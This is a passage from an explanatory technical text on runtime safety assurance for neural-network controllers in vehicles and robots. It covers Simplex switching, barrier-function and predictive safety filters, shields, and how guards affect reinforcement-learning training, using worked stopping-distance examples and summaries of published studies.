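The proof also assumes that the sensors report the true state, so it does not hold if the radar misses the parked van. In this form, the proof covers only the moment each cycle begins. If the machine could hit something in the middle of a cycle, the decision module has to check the whole path.

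### Computing the recoverable region

A single formula gives the recoverable region of a braking rover, but most machines need more elaborate methods. The traditional method uses a Lyapunov function, V(x), which assigns each state *x* a number that falls while the fallback is in control, as energy does in a pendulum with friction. Engineers look for a level *c* such that every state with V(x) ≤ c is safe. If the fallback takes over in one of these states, V cannot rise above *c*, so the machine stays safe.

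A common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where *x* lists the machine's deviations from its target state and P is a matrix. The states where V is below the chosen level form an ellipsoid. If the machine follows the linear equation ẋ = Ax under its fallback, engineers choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. At runtime, the decision module can check whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid with only a few multiplications.

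An ellipsoid is symmetrical, but the true recoverable region may not be. Because the ellipsoid has to fit inside that region, it can leave out recoverable states, which the decision module then treats as unrecoverable. If a single function has to work for every load and road surface, the ellipsoid must be even smaller.

Reachability analysis can follow the true shape more closely. Starting from a set of states, a program computes all the states that the machine could reach under its fallback, given every allowed disturbance. If every possible path ends in a region already known to be recoverable, without passing through an unsafe state, the starting states are recoverable too. Computers can rarely represent these sets exactly, so the program encloses them in simple shapes such as boxes. Each new box has to contain every state reachable from the previous one, including from its empty corners,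 so the excess builds up, a problem called the wrapping effect. Taylor models reduce it by describing the set's curved shape with a polynomial and enclosing only the remaining error in an interval. Tight calculations are often too slow to run while the machine is moving, so engineers usually do them in advance.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods for a path-following wheeled robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They use a stability proof to find a core region, then add states from which reachability analysis shows that the fallback is guaranteed to reach the core. They repeat this for separate ranges of the system's parameters and store the results. At runtime, the decision module builds the region that fits the current conditions, so it need not assume the worst combination of conditions.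 It can also choose between several fallbacks. Its calculations took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

These methods need a limit on the size of disturbances. If wind gusts have no firm upper limit, no state is certain to be recoverable. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) proposes a supervisor for such systems that estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed period and rejects a command if that probability exceeds a chosen limit. This guarantee is weaker than the induction proof because it allows some risk and covers only a limited time. Over a longer period, even the best fallback is more likely to meet a gust it cannot handle.

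### When the delivery vehicle has to switch

Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes are guaranteed to deliver 6 m/s², and the network could accelerate at up to 3 m/s² until the decision module's next check. If the module lets the network continue for one more period, the vehicle might cover some distance at rising speed and then have to brake from that higher speed. With speed *v*, decision period *T*, worst-case acceleration *a* and guaranteed braking *b*, the module can let the network continue only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

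vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

| Decision period | Guaranteed braking | Distance covered before the next check | Braking distance after it | Distance at which the guard must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 1.5 m | 19.5 m | 21.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 7.9 m | 22.7 m | 30.6 m |
| 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 39.0 m | 40.5 m |

Checking every half second instead of every tenth of a second adds almost 10 m to the distance at which the guard has to act, and halving the guaranteed braking adds almost 20 m. The guarantee has to hold throughout the operational design domain, so if the vehicle is allowed to drive on wet roads where only 3 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, the guard has to act at 40.5 m on dry roads too. Designers can avoid this only if the guard can reliably detect that the road is dry. Jäger and colleagues seek this kind of gain by adapting the region to current conditions.

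The decision module can also switch at a shorter distance if it checks the network's actual command. If the network proposes to hold its speed at 15 m/s, the command is acceptable down to 20.3 m with checks every 0.1 s, and down to 26.3 m with checks every 0.5 s. This reduces the switching distance by less than a metre in the first case and by more than four metres in the second. All of these figures assume that the brakes respond immediately. A delay of 0.2 s would add about three metres to the 21.0 m.

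### What the fallback costs

On a narrow street full of parked vans, a guard that acts at 40.5 m will intervene much more often than one that acts at 21.0 m, and these interventions reduce the number of deliveries. Suppose the maker gives the vehicle a more capable fallback, which brakes first and can then drive slowly along a mapped route. The vehicle makes 12 deliveries an hour under the network and 4 under the fallback. If the fallback is in control for a share *q* of the time, the vehicle averages 12 − 8*q* deliveries an hour. With the fallback in control 5% of the time, it makes 11.6 deliveries an hour, a loss of about 3%. At 40%, it makes 8.8, a loss of more than a quarter.

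With the original fallback, which only stops the vehicle, the figures would be 11.4 and 7.2. A better fallback therefore recovers some of the loss when interventions are frequent, but it is harder to verify. If interventions are rare, designers have little reason to make the fallback more complex.

### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. That may be acceptable when testing a new controller, but a delivery vehicle has to continue its round. The simplest rule would return control to the network as soon as its command passes the check again.

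This rule can make control switch rapidly between the network and the guard. Suppose the guard checks every 0.1 s and starts braking at 21.0 m. At the next check, the vehicle is 19.5 m from the obstacle and travelling at 14.4 m/s. The guard needs slightly less than 19.5 m at that speed, so it returns control to the network. If the network holds its speed, the vehicle is 18.1 m away at the following check, and the guard brakes again. This would jolt the cargo and wear out the brakes, and the network would never keep control long enough to be useful.

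Phan and colleagues note that the rule for returning control does not affect safety, because the decision module still checks every command. They propose two rules stricter than the simple one. The module can simulate the network for a number of future cycles and hand back control only if none of them would trigger another switch. Or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the switching boundary. In their experiments, the exact number of cycles or distance made little difference.

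Alternation is more dangerous when the decision module also switches between several fallbacks. Each fallback may have its own Lyapunov function, and a state that is low on one may be high on another. Repeated switching could then raise the machine's energy step by step, even though each fallback would reduce it on its own. Jäger and colleagues describe two remedies from control theory. Engineers can prove that the energy falls at each switch, or require a minimum dwell time that keeps each fallback in control long enough for the energy to fall.

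### Checking a plan instead of verifying the fallback

Verifying the fallback in advance is often the hardest part of a Simplex design. For linear systems, engineers can derive a fallback and a switching rule by solving a standard type of matrix problem, but nonlinear systems have no such direct method. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified fallback controller. Its decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, and replaces that sequence only with another one that passes the check.

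For the delivery vehicle, a plan might consist of the network's command for the next 0.1 s, followed by braking to a halt and staying there. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which may itself be an unverified neural network, produces a plan that begins with this command.
3. The decision module simulates the plan or, if there is uncertainty, computes all the states that the machine could reach. The plan passes if it is permanently safe, meaning that the machine stays safe throughout the plan and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
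4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command, unless it is the only one left.

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem establishes that a machine stays safe whatever the learned controller and the planner produce, provided it starts with a permanently safe plan and its decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is again by induction. After the machine carries out the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe. The module can replace it only with another permanently safe plan, so the machine always has one.

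A module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem but be useless. The transparency theorem therefore gives three conditions under which the machine carries out the learned controller's command in every cycle. Each command must leave the machine in a state from which some permanently safe plan exists. The planner must find a permanently safe plan that begins with the command whenever there is one, and the module must accept every permanently safe plan. Real planners miss some of these plans and real checks reject some, and both failures cause needless interventions.

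Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. In another test, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The planner used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

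| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (1,500 ft required) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let the separation fall below even the usual 500-foot limit for a near collision, and Black-Box Simplex improved safety. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but diverted them much further than necessary, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them fly nearly straight.

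This approach requires more computation at runtime. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, computing the reachable states took about 1.5 ms on a laptop, and about 2 ms when disturbances affected every step. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the module made a decision every two seconds. One processor could therefore simulate about 110 seconds of flight between decisions, or only about seven seconds for each of 15 aircraft. Checking longer plans in time would require faster code or several processors.

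The safety claim still depends on an accurate model of the machine and a correct decision module. That module now contains a simulator or a reachability program, which is much more complex than a test of whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid, so its probability of imperfection may be higher. A design team that cannot verify any adequate fallback may accept that risk, but a team with a simple braking program has less to gain from this approach.

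### Retraining the network after an intervention

A network that is not retrained may repeat the mistake that caused the switch when the decision module returns control to it. Phan and colleagues add retraining in their Neural Simplex Architecture. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out. A program simulates what each command would have done over one time step and uses the result as a training example. The network receives a large penalty if the command would have led out of the recoverable region, and a reward for performance otherwise.

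The network could instead be trained on the fallback's commands, but it would then learn to imitate the fallback and might lose the performance the designers wanted from it. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of handling unrecoverable commands during initial training on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep upright. One version replaced the network's command with the fallback's and continued training, while the other penalized the network for its command and ended the run safely. They trained networks for a million time steps with each of two standard learning algorithms and tested them from 1,000 random starting states. With both algorithms, the networks trained on the fallback's commands produced an unrecoverable command in every test run, and those trained with penalties never did.

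The result shows that the choice of training examples matters a great deal, since a network that is never penalized for its own bad commands has little chance to learn to avoid them. It is modest evidence of reliability, because a thousand runs without a failure establish only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to the simulated pendulum. Retraining the network in service weakens even this evidence, but it does not affect the induction proof, which requires no assumptions about the network.

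*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that in Neural Simplex the safe side communicates with the learned side only about low-level control, whereas Perception Simplex applies the architecture to perception.

### Real-time reachability on small racing cars

Researchers have also built Simplex systems on real machines, where the assumptions of the proof are harder to satisfy. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested three steering controllers on one-tenth-scale F1/10 cars: a program that follows a fixed path, one that steers towards the largest gap, and a neural network that learned from the path follower to steer from camera images.

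Their decision module makes 20 decisions a second. Each time, it computes where the car could be over the next 1.0 s if the car held the proposed command, and encloses those positions in boxes. It assumes other cars will keep their speed and direction. If the boxes overlap an obstacle, a wall or another car's predicted positions, the fallback takes over. The learned controller gets control back only after 30 safe periods in a row, or 1.5 s. The module has 25 ms for each calculation. It starts with a coarse estimate, then halves the time step and recalculates as long as another round is predicted to finish in time, which removes some false alarms.

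Musau and colleagues did not verify their fallback, a slower version of the gap-following program that is limited to 0.3 m/s and stops when an obstacle is within half a metre. Unlike the check in the Simplex proof, theirs establishes only that the proposed command will cause no collision for one second, not that the fallback can recover from the next state. They chose one second partly because the car can stop within that time at speeds below 1.5 m/s, and they acknowledge that the car could still enter a state from which a collision is inevitable.

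In simulation, they ran each controller five times for a minute in each of 12 settings, which differed in speed, obstacles and number of opponents. Their reported percentages correspond to these numbers of runs with a collision:

| Controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera-based network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

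Simplex helped the path follower and the network greatly, but it made the gap follower worse. All ten of the gap follower's collisions under Simplex happened in runs with two opponents at 0.5 m/s, a setting in which it had no collisions on its own. An unverified fallback can therefore cause collisions as well as prevent them. In this case, the fallback may have got in the opponents' way, since it drives at no more than 0.3 m/s. Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the fallback was then in control far more often.

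Uncertainty about the car also reduced the network's time in control. When the module had the car's exact position and motion parameters, the network was in control 80% of the time. When the parameters could be up to 30% off, this fell to 45%. At those shares, the delivery vehicle's rate would fall from 10.4 to 7.6 deliveries an hour. When the car also had to estimate its own position from sensor data, the network's share was 42% at the same level of uncertainty. It was less than 2% when the parameters could be 45% off, because the boxes were then so large that they almost always touched something.

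With the 25 ms limit, calculations on the car's own computer took about 10 ms on average. Across all settings, fewer than 2% missed their deadline. The system ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will finish. A verified design would need such a guarantee, or a rule that switches to the fallback whenever a check is late.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, address timing by dividing one computer into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network, and the other contains the decision module, the fallback and the connections to the motors. They built two systems this way.

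The first is a pendulum on a rotating arm, which a small neural network with 769 parameters keeps upright. The recoverable region is an ellipsoid in which xᵀPx is below 1. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1, a gap wide enough to prevent rapid switching between the two controllers. In one test, someone pushed the pendulum so hard that the network began to lose control. The fallback brought it back near the upright position, and the network then resumed. The module also switches to the fallback if the network's output is late.

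Calculating xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond, but a complete exchange with the network took up to 3.976 ms of the 4 ms control period. To save time, Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state, not the predicted next one. This breaks the induction, because a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. They argue that there is a margin because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, and they never saw the problem in extensive experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled points on the ellipsoid's boundary without finding any unrecoverable state. This is good evidence for the margin, but as they acknowledge, sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

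The second system is a wheeled rover that drives along a 20-metre corridor. Its network receives three lidar distances, to the front and diagonally to each side, and sets the speed and rate of turn. Because the wheels slip on the smooth floor, the researchers chose the safety limits by experiment instead of computing a recoverable region. As the rover approaches a wall or obstacle, the guard limits its speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three zones and to 1 m/s in the next, and stops it in the innermost. After a stop, a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within the 100 ms lidar period.

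Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, raising its top speed from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the guard slowed it several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. They had kept the guard's side zones small to avoid constant stops in the narrow corridor, and they justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s. The rover's success is therefore less reassuring, because the attack made that assumption false. To rely on the guard alone, they would have to set the zones for the rover's full speed of about 3 m/s and accept more stops.

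In the two outer zones, the rover's guard only reduced the commanded speed and left the network in control, so the rover could keep moving along the corridor while close to a wall.

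## Correcting a learned controller's commands instead of replacing them

A *safety filter* generalises what the rover's guard did in its outer zones. Given the network's proposed command, the filter finds and executes the closest command that keeps the machine in the recoverable region. If the proposed command already does this, the filter passes it on unchanged.

### Barrier functions

The filter needs a quick way to tell which commands are acceptable. A barrier function, h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the recoverable region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The filter then limits how fast this number may fall:

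dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designers choose the positive constant γ. Deep inside the region, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. Near the boundary it is allowed to fall only slowly, and on the boundary it must not fall at all. A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 implies that the requirement on the boundary would be enough by itself to keep the system inside the region. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a rule that applies only on the boundary is impractical because the boundary has no thickness, so filters start to restrict commands before the system reaches it.

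The safety proof is short:

1. The machine starts in the recoverable region, so h is at least zero.
2. The filter accepts only commands for which h falls no faster than γh.
3. A quantity that falls at exactly that rate follows the curve h(0)e^(−γt), which never drops below zero.
4. Since h stays on or above this curve, the machine never leaves the region.

The proof works only if the machine always has a command that satisfies the condition. A function h is a *control barrier function* if such a command exists in every state where h is at least zero.

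For the delivery vehicle and a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the gap to the obstacle, v is the speed, and a now stands for the guaranteed braking. This is the gap that would remain if the vehicle braked fully from now on. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

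u ≤ a(γh − v)/v

With a gap of 30 m, a speed of 15 m/s and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², h is 11.25 m. If γ is 1 per second, the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s². If γ is 2, it allows acceleration of 3 m/s², the most the network can command. At h = 0, the limit is −a, or full braking, for any γ. The limit is never below −a while h is positive, so the brakes can always meet it, and h is a control barrier function.

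| Gap at 15 m/s | h | Highest acceleration allowed, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.25 m | 2.5 m/s² | no restriction | no restriction |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | no restriction |
| 25 m | 6.25 m | −3.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² | no restriction |
| 21 m | 2.25 m | −5.1 m/s² | −4.2 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

If the network commands a constant 15 m/s, the filter starts to slow the vehicle 33.75 m from the obstacle when γ is 1, and 20.25 m from it when γ is 10. A Simplex switch that checks every 0.1 s would also take over at 20.25 m. The filter brakes gently when γ is small but slows the vehicle early, even if the network was about to steer around the obstacle, whereas a large γ lets the network's commands through unchanged for longer and makes the eventual braking harder.

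The proof assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals. Suppose γ is 10 and the gap is 21 m. The filter allows acceleration of 3 m/s², and the vehicle holds it until the next update 0.1 s later. By then h is −0.02 m, so the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Designers have to add a margin for this small error or check the whole interval between updates.

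The filter can correct the commanded acceleration only if that acceleration appears in the rate of change of h. It does in the vehicle's h, which includes the stopping distance, because stopping distance depends on speed and the command changes speed directly. If h were only the gap, d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the commanded acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues point to extended methods for such cases.

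### Finding the closest command

Many machines have several commands at once, such as steering and braking. If the effect of the commands u on the state x has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves this problem in every control cycle:

minimise ½‖u − u_net‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

Here u_net is the network's proposal, and the left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. Because u enters the constraint linearly and the objective is a squared distance, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. With a single constraint, there is a formula for the answer, as *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows. For the delivery vehicle, the filter takes the smaller of the network's acceleration and the limit.

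Suppose a drone must stay at least 3 m from a mast and is now 5 m away, so h is 2 m. With γ at 1, it may approach at no more than 2 m/s. If the network proposes flying towards the mast at 4 m/s and sideways at 3 m/s, the filter reduces the approach speed to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Switching to a fallback controller that hovers would stop both movements.

The constraint covers every possible command at once. The filter therefore stays sound even if a controller proposes many commands and picks among the accepted ones, provided the filter has access to the full state and a correct model (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*).

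What counts as "closest" is also a design choice. A vehicle can avoid a van by braking or by turning, and which one the program selects depends on how many degrees of steering the designers count as equal to 1 m/s² of braking. Both satisfy the barrier condition, but turning may surprise a driver in the next lane.

### When the filter gets in the way

The filter can keep the drone safe and still prevent it from reaching its destination. Suppose the destination lies directly behind the mast, and the network always flies straight towards it. The filter gradually slows the drone until it hovers 3 m from the mast, while the network keeps commanding it forward. The filter has prevented a collision, but the delivery never arrives.

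Control engineers normally prove that a controller will bring a machine to its target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that adding a filter can invalidate this proof, even when the unfiltered controller reaches the target from every starting point. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses three such failures, in which the machine stops in the wrong place (like the drone), moves away without limit, or repeats the same loop forever. The safety proof needs only the filter. But different barrier functions for the same hazard can produce different behaviour, so designers have to test the filter and controller together to check that the machine will complete its task.

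### Model error and impossible demands

As with a Simplex switch, engineers can allow for model errors of limited size. For the filter, they do this by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance in a given range. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the range has flat sides and corners, like a box, the filter only has to check the corners.

Suppose the delivery vehicle may be on a downhill slope of up to 1 in 20, which adds about 0.5 m/s² to its acceleration. In the worst case, the brakes provide a net deceleration of 5.5 m/s². The designers must replace 6 with 5.5 in h, which reduces h from 11.25 m to 9.5 m in the 30 m example, and subtract 0.5 m/s² from the limit on u. With γ at 1, the filter requires 2.5 m/s² of braking instead of 1.5. On level ground the extra braking is unnecessary, and it is part of the filter's *conservativeness*, the capability lost when a guard intervenes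 even though no harm would have followed.

A disturbance outside the assumed range can push the machine out of the recoverable region. If a van pulls out 18 m ahead of the vehicle on a level road, h drops to −0.75 m, and the filter with γ at 1 requires 6.3 m/s² of braking. The brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking would still reduce the speed at impact from 15 m/s to 3 m/s, but if the software reported an error and repeated its last command, the vehicle would hit the van at full speed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller for these cases, even though a barrier filter does not need one in theory.

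Constraints can also conflict. A rule about the van ahead may require hard braking while a rule about a lorry close behind forbids it. Each rule may be possible to satisfy alone, but the proof requires a command that satisfies them all. Designers have to show that such a command always exists or decide in advance which rule to relax.

### Predictive safety filters

Finding a barrier function for a complicated machine is hard for the same reasons that computing its recoverable region is. A predictive safety filter avoids this by planning ahead. It needs only a terminal set, a small set of states that engineers know to be safe, such as standing still with nothing in the way. A state is recoverable if the filter can find a safe path from it to this set.

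*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out the method. In each cycle:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in the terminal set. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the network's.
3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the first command, and the filter stores the rest as a backup.
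4. If it finds none, the machine carries out the next command of the stored backup, which leads to the terminal set.

Like a predictive filter, Black-Box Simplex stores a checked plan, and its safety argument is much the same. But its decision module can only accept or reject the plan it receives, whereas a predictive filter can adjust the first command until a safe plan exists. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding variant, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for the best plan.

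The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set. At 6 m/s², the delivery vehicle needs 2.5 s to stop from 15 m/s. If the filter plans only 2 s ahead, it finds no safe plan above 12 m/s, even on an empty road. Engineers can lengthen the plan, which takes more computation and makes the prediction less accurate, or look for a larger terminal set, which takes more work in advance.

A predictive filter makes the smallest change it can now, regardless of how large a change it will need later. Suppose the network keeps commanding 15 m/s, the gap is 20 m, and the filter runs every 0.1 s. The filter brakes at about 1 m/s² in the first cycle, which is just enough to keep a safe stop possible, and then at the full 6 m/s² in the next. A barrier filter with a small γ would spread the braking over a longer distance.

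*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains that the search is a quadratic program if the machine's equations are linear and the limits have flat sides. For nonlinear equations it becomes a nonconvex problem, which a solver may fail to solve in time even when a solution exists. In that case the stored backup keeps the machine safe, but it intervenes needlessly.

The backup can fail if the model used to plan it is inaccurate. The 2018 method accounts for model error by computing a tube around the predicted path that contains the true path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with time, and the filter keeps all of it away from obstacles. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution, because it allows the plan to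 break the limits slightly, and they prove that it guides the machine back to states where the original filter works. This is useful for limits that a machine can exceed briefly without harm, such as a maximum speed, but less useful for collisions, because returning to those states does not undo the damage.

### Shields

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "never enter the junction before the barrier has opened". Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method that uses such a rule and a finite-state model of the surroundings to build a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions.

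For a simple rule such as avoiding collisions, a program can construct the shield in four steps:

1. Mark every state in which a collision has happened.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Suppose a model divides the street into cells. In each step, the vehicle can change its speed by one cell per step, up to a maximum of two, and then it moves. It is travelling at one cell per step and has two free cells between it and an obstacle. If it speeds up to two, it uses both free cells. In the next step it can slow down only to one, so it hits the obstacle. The program therefore marks the state that speeding up leads to, and the shield forbids speeding up while the vehicle can still avoid a collision.

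The finished shield needs only a table of permitted actions, but it may permit a fatal action if the model used to build it leaves out something that can happen, such as a door opening. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* acknowledges that the method needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and argues that no method can avoid this requirement.

Shields also scale badly to machines whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Zhong and colleagues build a finite model of such machines by dividing their states and commands into a grid. With 100 values for each variable, a vehicle described by its position and speed has 10,000 states, while a drone described by three positions and three speeds has a trillion.

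### Choosing between the methods

| | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers verify | Recoverable region, fallback and switching rule | That h is a control barrier function, and the program that solves the quadratic program | Terminal set, the controller that holds the machine there, and the plan check | That the finite model includes every outcome that can really occur |
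| Computing in each cycle | From a simple formula to a full simulation | A small quadratic program | A plan over the whole horizon | Looking up a table |
| Smoothness | Jumps to the fallback | Usually smooth | Small changes at first, sometimes followed by hard ones | Jumps between listed actions |
| Allowance for model error | Smaller recoverable region | Worst case added to the condition | Tubes around the planned path | Extra outcomes in the model |
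| When no proposed or corrected command passes | The fallback acts | Needs a separate fallback | The stored plan continues | Cannot happen in an unmarked state; needs a separate fallback elsewhere |

In simulation, Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a vehicle whose main controller accelerated at full power towards a barrier. The switches jumped from full acceleration to full braking. The filters intervened more gradually but were slightly more conservative. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics* gives conditions under which a barrier filter's command changes continuously. One condition is that the network's own commands do not jump.

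Counting interventions is a poor way to compare these guards. As the delivery vehicle approaches a van, a barrier filter with a small γ may correct its speed slightly in dozens of cycles, while a switch intervenes once and brakes hard. Hobbs and colleagues suggest also measuring the size of each correction, how close the machine was to danger, and how large a region the guard leaves for the main controller.

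For the delivery vehicle, a barrier filter has a clear advantage on fast roads, where sudden braking is dangerous. The advantage is smaller on a quiet street, where early corrections mainly slow deliveries. The filter's formula is about as simple as the switching rule, so it adds little to the guard's probability of imperfection. A predictive filter makes more sense for a machine such as an agile drone, for which engineers can describe a safe hover but not the whole recoverable region. Shields suit decisions between a few distinct actions, such as whether to enter a junction.

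### Training with the guard switched on

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and learns from the rewards it receives. A guard can keep the machine safe during training, but if the guard always brakes to prevent a crash, the network may never learn to brake.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap et al., 2022) tested whether this happens. The researchers trained 880 networks on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and four types of guard, two that switch and two that filter. For each combination of settings, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, then tested every network 100 times with the guard and 100 times without it.

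In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The guard enforces a speed limit that falls as the target gets closer. These are the averages for PPO in two dimensions, with a switching guard that checks a precomputed region:

| Training method | Docked with guard | Docked without guard | Interventions per run with guard | Violations per run without guard |
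|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No guard, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Guard, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Guard, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Guard, learning from the guard's commands | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

The networks trained with a guard but no penalty docked almost as often without the guard as with it, so by success rate alone they did not depend on it. But without the guard, they broke a safety limit in 155 of about 230 steps in an average run. Adding a penalty for each intervention during training nearly eliminated both the interventions and the violations.

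The networks that learned from the guard's commands never docked, and the guard intervened at nearly every step. Without the guard, their runs lasted only 18 steps on average. Phan and colleagues saw a similar failure on their pendulum when they trained networks on the fallback's commands.

The networks depended on the guard more obviously when the guard simulated its fallback at each step instead of checking a precomputed region. In two dimensions, PPO networks trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with this guard and 34% without it. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%, so the penalty reduced the dependence but did not remove it. In three dimensions, the networks trained with a penalty docked in 89% of runs with the guard and 92% without it. Results also varied between random seeds, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a guard always carries some risk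 of dependence.

The study found that switching guards were better for training than filters. A switch steps in only at the last moment, so training includes more of the consequences of the network's own actions, while a filter steers the machine away from the boundary earlier. But training without a guard and penalising violations was the most consistent method overall. The study recommends training with both a guard and a penalty when the machine has to stay safe while it learns, as a real vehicle does. The evidence for SAC is weaker because networks trained with it rarely docked, and the reward values had been chosen for PPO.

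A network's dependence on its guard matters even if the guard is never switched off in service, because each necessary intervention counts as a network failure in Littlewood and Rushby's bound. If the guard must intervene hundreds of times per run, p_A is close to 1 and the safety claim depends on the guard alone. If it must intervene about once per run, p_A is lower but still far above 0.001, assuming each run counts as one demand.

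Other researchers evaluate networks with the guard on and reach more favourable conclusions about training with it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that using a predictive filter during training eliminated violations, helped networks learn from fewer examples, and made the filtered machine perform better and move more smoothly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained without any information about the filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. This is compatible with Hamilton and colleagues' results, because the theorem concerns a network that keeps its filter and can train indefinitely, while they tested networks after limited training, with the filter removed.

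*Learning When to Act* (2026) measures what a guard contributes to a network that chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Without the guard and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 s on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s on a quadrotor drone. A measure of how far the machine strayed from its target state roughly doubled on the cart and tripled on the drone. But when the researchers fixed the waiting time for the pendulum and let the network choose only the command, the guard overrode it in 80.6% of steps. The pendulum stayed under control mainly because of the conventional controller behind the guard, so good performance with the guard on was little evidence of the network's own ability.

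*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots in a competitive game learn tactics that avoid needless corrections. The filter searches for a safe action near the proposed one and switches to a fallback if it finds none. Both the fallback and the function that judges whether an action is safe are learned. The filter may work well, but engineers cannot verify it as they can the delivery vehicle's stopping-distance formula, so it cannot support the same safety claim.

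## What the guard can see

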